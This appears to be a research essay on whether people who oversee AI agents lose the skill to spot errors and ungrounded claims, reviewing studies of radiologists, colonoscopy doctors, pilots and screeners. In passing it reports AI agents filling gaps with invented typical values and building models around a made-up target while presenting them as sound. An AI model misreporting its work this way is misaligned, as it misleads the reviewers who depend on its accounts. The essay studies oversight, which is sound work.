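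According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, earlier studies suggest that people rely too heavily on a computer's marks mainly when the marks are there from the start, and less when the marks appear after they have made a first decision. An underwriter usually first learns about a case from the agent's report, so she has no earlier decision of her own to compare with it.

### Lower alertness and rare errors

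Repeated success gives people little reason to stay alert. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley add that monitoring depends on people's workload and on how reliable and consistent the automation is. The programmers who caught fewer silent defects after one correct task may have relaxed in a similar way.

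People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for this low-prevalence effect among experts at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

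The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The radiologists had the skill to find most of these cancers but did not always apply it when cancer was rare.

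The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. So the radiologists needed more evidence to flag a case in the clinic, and they may also have been somewhat worse there at telling cases with cancer from those without it. Differences between the two settings other than how common cancer was could explain some of these results.

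*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias has exaggerated the average.

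Mind wandering may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and often asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Participants got no feedback on their answers, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller criterion shifts without feedback, so both results may hold under their own conditions.

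That finding about feedback makes it harder to train reviewers. An underwriter needs feedback to learn which of her suspicions are sound. But if she gets it after every report and nearly every report is grounded, she will also learn to expect grounded work. Feedback given in occasional summaries showed no such effect, but that result comes from a single publication.

Adding reviewers may not help much either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several people's judgements did not reduce misses when 10% of images contained a target, because individuals missed more than half of the targets.

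In all these studies, people looked for visible targets rather than omissions, such as a missing survey. Ungrounded claims are also not always rare, so the effect should matter more for the retrained customer-support agent, which seldom made unsupported claims, than for the web-searching assistants, which made them far more often.

### Choosing to check less

A reviewer may check less because they have worked out that checking is no longer worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. In one example, an error wastes 600 minutes if it gets through but takes only 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it, so catching it saves 590 minutes. When a draft contains an error, finding it takes 5 minutes on average, so each further minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile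 only while the chance that an error remains is above 5 in 590, or about 0.85%.

A reviewer who knows how often the agent errs should check until the chance falls to that level, then stop. The formulas give these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
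| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

As the agent improves, this reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors, even though she is as skilled as ever. A manager who looked only at that share might think her skill had declined.

Misplaced trust looks much the same to an observer. If the agent errs in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses about 33 once someone has dealt with the errors she missed. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer checking company figures. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

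The model also penalizes errors but not missing support. An ungrounded claim that happens to be true leads to no penalty later, so a reviewer following the model would let it through.

Even if checking less is sensible, it gives her less practice, so she could eventually lose some skill. If she came to need 10 minutes on average to find an error instead of 5, the break-even point would double to 1.7%. She would then let through twice as many errors from an agent that erred in 10% of drafts, even if she still chose well how long to check.

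### How to tell the routes apart

The basic test for loss of skill is to remove the temporary influences on a reviewer and measure what she can still do. Researchers could give her a short session when she is fresh, tell her that half the reports are ungrounded, and pay her well for accuracy. They could also hide each report's conclusion until she has judged the evidence. She has probably lost skill if her d′ under these conditions falls over a year of using agents and the d′ of similar reviewers who don't use agents does not. If her d′ holds up, something other than lost skill explains her misses at work.

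Changing one condition at a time would then help to find the cause. If she does worse when she sees the conclusion first, the AI's answer is influencing her. If her criterion rises when only 2% of the reports are ungrounded but her d′ stays the same, rarity is the likely cause. Asking what she was thinking about, as Dewis and colleagues did, could reveal lapses of attention. Telling her the agent's true error rate would make her check more if she had trusted the agent too much, but should change nothing if she already knew the rate. Higher stakes should make her check more in either case, but extra checking will help little if she no longer recognises ungrounded work when she sees it.

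Employers usually have only records of everyday work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter reviews, fewer disagreements with the agent and fewer requests for information, but all three could also mean that the agent has improved and the reviewer has sensibly adjusted. They also suggest planting known errors. This is better because the employer knows the right answer, and the mammogram study shows that planted cases can go unrecognised as planted. But a missed error does not show why the reviewer missed it, so planting errors cannot replace the test under favourable conditions.

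### A year of AI-assisted cancer planning

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking expert intuition under AI use, though it did not include such a test. The study followed the first 12 months of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment in a North American hospital system with five sites. Radiation treatment has to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. An oncologist directs the care, a physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist works out a plan of doses. The tool, called RadPlan in the paper, proposes an initial plan that they can review and change.

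The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while they worked. By the hospital's usual measures, planning was 15% faster with the tool and the plans were slightly better.

Some clinicians were still uneasy. An oncologist with 16 years' experience said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a plan for a complex case, but he found that this happened less often after he had used RadPlan routinely. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they were not perfect.

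The researchers also saw changes in behaviour. One dosimetrist normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but after seeing the AI's plan she often stopped at one or two. She said she might be skipping some of her "usual tinkering". No errors followed, and the plans stayed within acceptable limits.

By month nine, at least three dosimetrists admitted that they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal exercise, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. The paper doesn't report how long they took. It also attributes a remark from the exercise, about having "unlearned" some techniques, to a physicist, so it is unclear who took part.

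The slower planning fits a loss of practice, but it concerns producing plans, not noticing faults in them. The dosimetrist's shorter search could be a loss of thoroughness, the influence of seeing the AI's plan first, or a reasonable response to a tool that usually did well. The oncologist's account is the most relevant to noticing ungrounded work, but it also has an explanation other than lost skill. If the AI's plans contained fewer faults, he should have felt alarmed less often even if his skill was intact. To find out whether his skill had declined, someone would have had to show him plans with known faults.

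The study had no comparison group and relied mostly on self-reports. Interviewers asked how "sharp" participants' intuition felt, which may have suggested to them that it had declined. Some participants feared staff cuts and used records of the AI's mistakes to argue that the hospital still needed them, so they had a reason to emphasize AI's possible harms. Any decline could also have been worse than it appeared, because the researchers responded to early concerns by adding a display of colleagues' decisions and reasons, which participants said helped them resist following the AI blindly. Ehsan and colleagues propose measuring error rates without AI in future studies, which would be closer to the measure used in colonoscopy research.

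RadPlan was also a planning tool, not an agent that delivers a finished report. Clinicians could examine the proposed doses themselves, so they had to judge whether a plan was good rather than whether anyone had checked its claims.

Experienced staff stayed wary in unusual cases. One oncologist with 20 years' experience described ignoring the AI's plan for a tricky case with unusual anatomy. In routine cases, even sceptics thought it rational to trust the tool and move faster. This pattern looks more like a choice about where to focus effort than a general loss of skill, although less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure in complex cases too.

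That kind of wariness works only when a case looks unusual. An agent that fills gaps with typical values, such as the 0.45 m floor height, makes the case look ordinary.

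## Performance when the AI is taken away

The oncologist who felt his intuition weakening may have been right, but nobody tested him. Researchers have come closer to such a test in colonoscopy, where a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps. AI software can analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. With the software off, doctors have to notice polyps themselves, and clinic records show how often they did so before and after they got used to the boxes.

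The standard measure is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer. The rate does not measure sensitivity (d′), because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. It can fall because doctors notice less or hurry more, or because fewer of their patients have adenomas.

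### Poland: a fall within months

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment automatically switched the AI on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free dates in the three months afterwards. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the software.

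The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). A drop this large would rarely happen by chance. After adjustment for the patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

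The fall was uneven. The paper's counts imply these rates for the four clinics:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI arrived, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |

Clinics 1 and 3 started with the highest rates and had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, in which a clinic that has had an unusually good three months usually does less well in the next three, even if nothing else changes. Without clinic 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

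On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a warning about the randomised trials of such software, which have reported an average gain of about 8 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial that compares their results with and without it will exaggerate what the AI adds. But the rate would also fall both with and without AI if fewer patients had adenomas, or if the doctors had less time for each patient.

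### Criticisms of the Polish study

Conditions at the clinics changed partway through the second period. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a more intense schedule could have left the doctors tired or short of time. The increase doesn't show that the doctors did more work overall, because the count excludes the screening colonoscopies that stopped. But the later patients came to the clinics by a partly different route and may have differed from the earlier ones.

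The recorded differences between the groups cannot explain much of the fall. The median age was 62 in the earlier group and 59 in the later one, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of people aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger people. The share of older patients would have had to drop by nearly 30 points for age group alone to lower the rate by 6 points. The later group also included more men, who have adenomas more often, which would tend to raise the rate. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out, since more than a third of the records lack a reason for the examination.

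In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) points out that the study lacked data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the camera. Without those data, readers cannot tell a hurried examination from a less skilled one. Zhou also found it unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients came on a day without AI. The doctors' detection rate was also below the American target of 35%, so doctors elsewhere might respond differently.

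Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of what AI can do and how it affects people, relay another objection, that a real loss of skill should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the number of advanced ones. Neither fell significantly. However, adenomas per colonoscopy did drop by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which matches the fall in the detection rate. The study was too small to rule out chance on that measure.

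Doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer, per colonoscopy before (0.062) and after (0.063). So if they were noticing less, they were probably missing small polyps. This is also weak evidence that the later patients were not just healthier, because healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas too.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors did nearly half of the later procedures without AI, and even with AI the doctor steers the camera and looks at the screen.

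A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining or judging which polyps matter. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as generating hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

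### Norway: no clear change

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, worked on both this study and the Polish one. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

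| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

The experienced doctors' fall of 1.1 points could easily be chance, and a change in their patients might account for most of it. The share of their patients who came for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% in the first phase to 8.0% in the last. About half of such patients have a polyp of this size, compared with a quarter of those who come with symptoms, so this change alone would lower the rate by about 0.8 points.

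The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and the increase was statistically significant. After the AI was taken away, their average detection rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than before they used it, but this overstates any lasting gain. The three of the seven doctors who started with the lowest detection rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the final average depends mostly on those who had found more from the start. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, which is close to no change.

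The AI helped these doctors while it was on but had no measurable effect on their performance after it was removed. But they also gained nearly a year and a half of ordinary experience between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

### How both results could be right

The two studies asked similar questions but differed in ways that could matter:

| | Poland | Norway |
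|---|---|---|
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
| When the doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After the clinics had removed it |
| Length | About three months before and three after | As long as each doctor needed; 43 months in all |
| Colonoscopies without AI by experienced doctors | 1,443 | 2,120 |

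Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.76 to 1.12. That allows for anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Polish interval was 0.53 to 0.89, so a true ratio of 0.8 would fit both studies. Dividing the Polish ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.03. This interval includes 1, which would mean no difference between the two results. The calculation is rough because the two studies counted different things.

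Those different measures could also hide a real effect. The steady figure for advanced adenomas suggests that the Polish doctors were missing small ones. If so, the Norwegian count would not have shown a similar change, because it ignored everything under 5 mm. But small polyps are the least dangerous, so a doctor could become measurably worse at noticing them without necessarily putting many patients at risk.

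Pedersen and colleagues favour an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If working with AI makes doctors less watchful on days without it, the effect might be a temporary lapse that fades once they stop using AI, rather than a loss of skill. The Norwegian study cannot confirm this because it did not measure the doctors during the weeks when they were alternating between working with and without AI.

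A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), provides partial evidence on whether doctors who use AI get worse at working without it. It followed one centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period. In 2,356 procedures without AI, the adenoma detection rate did not decline over time. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived improved, and those who had found few stayed the same.

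This counts against both the timing explanation and a gradual loss of skill, which should have grown worse over three years. But other causes could have raised detection over that time and hidden a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the results, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

A steady detection rate can also hide changes in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, cites a table showing that doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often without AI than with it, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. This possible harm comes from using the AI rather than losing it, but it makes the overall detection rate a doubtful measure of how well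 a doctor is looking.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have depended on the AI, in which case they should do no worse without it. Their detection rate did not rise while it was on, and some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing. The Polish doctors did slightly better with AI than without it in the same months (25.3% against 22.4%), but this difference could also be due to chance, so it is unclear whether they relied on the AI any more than the Norwegians did.

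In an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Norwegian trial, which the review does not include, supports that caution. The Polish and Norwegian results best fit a short-lived drop in watchfulness among doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, although the Japanese results give some reason to doubt even that.

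### Accountants, pilots and older tools

Doctors who use colonoscopy software still do the examination themselves. Other automation takes over the whole task, often for years, which makes evidence of lost skill easier to interpret. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article in *Nature*, describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. Accountants had used an automated accounting system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

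Habits of attention explain this less easily than they explain the Polish result, because the accountants had forgotten how to do work they had not needed to do by hand for years, rather than overlooked something on a screen. This loss could also weaken review, since an accountant who has forgotten how to calculate a figure has less idea of what it should be based on. But Lenharo's account describes forgotten tasks and does not mention a test of whether the accountants could still spot a faulty entry.

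Research on airline pilots suggests that one of these two abilities can decline more than the other. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of Casner and colleagues (2014), pilots who fly highly automated aircraft had largely kept their manual skills. Automation had done more damage to their awareness of the situation, their ability to diagnose failures and their decisions about what to do next. It had also made their minds wander more.

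In their reply to the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and his co-authors cite another aviation study, in which heavy use of automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. But if reasoning about the flight suffers more than handling the aircraft, a simple test of whether people can still do the job by hand could miss the more important loss. The reviewer of the flood-risk report needs to reason like a pilot diagnosing a failure, because she has to keep track of where each claim came from and notice when something is missing.

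Tools do not always erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' problem-solving. They also cite research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. A student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, but a driver can leave navigation entirely to the device. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI may do more harm than earlier tools because it takes over composing thoughts as well as storage and arithmetic.

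### People who are still learning

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire a skill in the first place. Lenharo reports an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them had access to the web and to instructions, and a randomly chosen half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

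The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect the kind of person who chooses to use one. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Lenharo interviewed, describes such users as "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own.

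The gap in diagnosing errors matters most for review. The engineers who used AI had just produced code, yet they understood less about how such code could go wrong than those who had worked without the assistant. If they later supervised an agent on similar tasks, they would start with fewer expectations to check its work against. But people answering a quiz question about an error know there is something to diagnose, while someone reading an agent's report gets no such prompt when a claim is unsupported. The experiment also covered only one task, so it does not show whether the engineers who used AI would have caught up with more experience.

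The inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed better with AI and kept no clear benefit once it was taken away, but they did not end up worse than before. More encouragingly, the Polish study *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors in total, so one or two unusually careful people could account for the difference.

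Colonoscopy software may also teach more than a coding assistant, because it shows learners where to look and they can then examine the polyp. A coding assistant that supplies finished code lets learners skip the reasoning behind it. In this respect, an agent that delivers a finished flood report is more like the coding assistant.

### Judging a notebook without AI

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to studying ungrounded work. Twenty designers, product managers, programmers and data scientists at a large technology company spent 30 minutes on a data-analysis task with an AI agent. They then spent 30 minutes without AI, improving a flawed plan and evaluating a flawed notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary.

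The task with the agent was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as stated in the instructions. In pilot runs, an agent given only the instructions invented a stand-in for leaving, then predicted it from the same data used to create it. For example, it might count everyone with few meetings as a leaver, then predict leaving from the number of meetings. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate without revealing anything about who leaves.

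Fifteen participants handed in a notebook with a trained model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people noticed it, although four of them had relevant expertise. The accuracy figures were real, but nothing supported the claim that the models predicted departures.

Without AI, more than half of the participants caught most of the defects that were visible in the wording, but almost nobody caught the defects that required comparing a claim with its evidence. As an example of the first kind, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who had not adopted the software under study. As an example of the second, the notebook reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, but its commentary explained what a negative correlation would mean without mentioning that there was no relationship. None of the 20 participants pointed this out.

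To catch ungrounded work, a reader has to compare each claim with its evidence. Here the evidence was in the same document, so the task was easier than reviewing a report whose survey is missing. But the study cannot show that using AI caused people to miss the defects, because Ma and colleagues did not test the participants beforehand and no comparison group did the first task by hand.

The half-hour with the agent shows how people can end up unable to judge work they have the skill to understand. Afterwards, Ma and colleagues asked participants about their model, such as what it used to make predictions and what it counted as leaving. People who stayed more involved in the work gave much better answers (a correlation of 0.73), but their notebooks were less complete. Participants with relevant expertise averaged 51%, compared with 22% for the others. Yet three of the eight experts scored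 zero, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. One of them started three helper agents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Half an hour is too short for these experts to have lost their skill. They had not applied it to this piece of work.

### What confidence can show

Asking people how able they feel is a poor substitute for such tests. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff on a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Respondents remained confident that their solutions to the harder problems were correct, but became less confident that they could prove it.

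Accuracy in the survey fell from 95.2% on the simplest problem to 47.8% on the most complex one, which is not evidence that skill declined between the first survey and the last. Respondents could also use ChatGPT on the problems, so the scores do not measure unaided performance. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests, and some people left or joined between surveys. The results therefore provide evidence only about confidence, and that evidence is weak.

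How people feel about their skills or their work can be a poor guide to how well they perform. Lenharo cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this does not show that anyone's skill has declined. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were much more confident in their finished notebooks, but their notebooks were no better than other people's.

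### The step to ungrounded work

We can conclude from these studies that relying on agents makes people worse at noticing ungrounded work only if we assume that looking for polyps, doing accounts or diagnosing faulty code uses the same abilities as noticing missing support. That assumption is plausible for some of these tasks and doubtful for others.

The comparison with checking AI reports is most doubtful for colonoscopy, which has the best measurements. A doctor who has become less watchful can recover by looking longer at the screen, but rereading the flood report will not reveal that a survey is missing. The AI in colonoscopy also helps the doctor notice things, while an agent that writes a report does the work and leaves the noticing entirely to the reader. A closer counterpart to the Polish study would give readers a program that flags unsupported claims only on some days, and count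 how many they catch on the days without it.

The accountants and Shen and Tamkin's engineers are more like the reader of an agent's report, because software had done work they would otherwise have done themselves. They had forgotten, or never learned, things that a reviewer needs to know. But noticing that somebody else has not done a task takes more than knowing how to do it. An underwriter could forget how to measure a floor and still remember to ask who measured it. The pilots' results suggest that she might also remain able to write a sound report herself but become slower to see what is wrong with someone else's.

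The agent's reader may also get less feedback than a doctor, who learns from a laboratory whether the polyp she removed was an adenoma. The reader may never learn which claims were ungrounded. Without that correction, her skill could fade faster, or she may never have had much skill to begin with. In the study by Ma and colleagues, almost nobody caught a claim that its own evidence contradicted or failed to support, though many participants had years of professional experience. If most reviewers are like them, they have little skill to lose, and a study of skill loss would have to begin with people who can already catch ungrounded claims, such as surveyors who reliably ask for the missing survey.

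## Practice meant to keep the skill

A surveyor who reliably asks for the missing survey has to keep doing so through years of reading agents' reports. Practitioners and researchers have suggested four main ways to help, each aimed at a different cause of missed errors:

| Remedy | What it is meant to counter | Main cost | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without AI at set times | Lack of practice | Slower and sometimes worse work | Airline pilots, and a few clinicians who use AI |
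| Predicting before looking | Being swayed by the AI's answer | A few minutes per case | A radiotherapy team, and people in experiments with AI advice |
| Planted errors with feedback | Errors being rare, and too little feedback | Preparing the errors, and more false alarms | Airport X-ray screeners, and people in laboratory search tasks |
| Rotation and limits on review load | Falling alertness | More staff and more handovers | Airport X-ray screeners |

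### Working without the AI

In Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of cancer planning, one clinician made at least one plan a week without the AI and called this "sharpening the blade". An oncologist did one session a week by hand and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI. These were personal habits, and nobody measured whether they preserved any skill.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration gave similar advice, encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. But Casner and colleagues found that pilots' flying skills had largely survived automation, while their ability to diagnose failures had declined more. Flying by hand may therefore maintain the skill that is less at risk.

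The same could happen to an underwriter who writes one flood report a month herself. She would practise finding surveys, but not noticing when somebody else's report lacks one. She could instead read an old report, mark the claims she doubts, and then check which ones the agent's log supports. That would be closer to her job and take less time.

Practicing by hand adds little to a team's working time when AI saves only a small share of it. In the cancer study, a physicist argued for "manual practice time", and an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." With that gain, a team that makes 20 plans a week would add less than 1% to its planning time by making one of them by hand. Practice adds much more when the AI does most of the work. If an agent reduces a flood report from six hours of writing to half an hour of review, 20 reports take 10 hours a week, and writing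 one of them by hand raises that to 15.5 hours.

Practising without AI may also harm clients or patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than without it, so they could miss a polyp on a practice day. Practising on past cases avoids this risk.

Working without AI may not help if the problem is attention rather than lost skill. That may have been the case for the Polish doctors, who still worked without AI on many days.

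### Predicting before looking

Another physicist in the cancer study started a weekly game. Before running the AI, team members guessed what it would propose, and the others bought a coffee for whoever came closest. Guessing made them think about the case before the AI's answer could influence them, and they quickly found out how close they were.

However, the bet rewards people for predicting the AI's answer, even if that answer is wrong. An underwriter who guesses a floor height of 0.45 m would win the coffee if the agent had guessed the same. She could instead list what a grounded report should contain before she opens it, such as a dated survey, a reference level and the name of an inspector. If the survey is missing, that item stays unticked on her list. This would take a minute or two per report, and she needs to know the subject well enough to write a good list.

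Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest letting people choose when, or whether, to see the AI's answer. In support, they cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think at the moment of decision can reduce over-reliance on AI. They add that users may like such systems less.

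This remedy has the most direct evidence from work with AI, but that evidence is still limited. Ghosh and colleagues got unclear results from the prompts they tested, and the emergency doctors who wrote their own notes first had only one invented entry to catch. Neither study shows whether making predictions for a year would preserve someone's ability to notice missing support.

### Planted errors in airport screening

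Real bombs are so rare in luggage that a screener could work for years without seeing one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which a computer occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the screen immediately shows whether the computer added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

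The idea of mixing artificial signals with real ones is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and factory inspectors. When the US government planned to test the idea in bomb screening, Cormier and Fobes (1996) wrote in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* that they expected planted items to work better at irregular intervals than at regular ones.

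In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners caught a larger share of the items as time went on. They may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport may have replaced as few as 10% of them each year. The study had no comparison group, because every screener worked with planted items.

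The study gives better evidence that planted items can measure skill. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them. Screeners who did better on planted items also caught more of the real ones. If a typical screener catches 79% of real items, a screener who scores one standard deviation higher on planted items would catch about 85%.

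Evidence that planted items improve detection comes mainly from experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews several. In one, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted short blocks in which half the bags had a target and people were told whether they were right. The blocks eliminated the increase in misses that occurs when targets are rare, but led to more false alarms. Such blocks also improved sensitivity (d′) in two later studies, one of professional baggage screeners and one of specialists who look for cervical cancer. The effect wears off after a few dozen cases.

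Chen and Howe hoped that planted targets would improve breast screening. In Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe tested a system in which one person instead of two did the first reading of each image, and the time saved was used for planted targets. The participants were young adults, not radiologists, and they searched for letters or blurred discs. They knew about the planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

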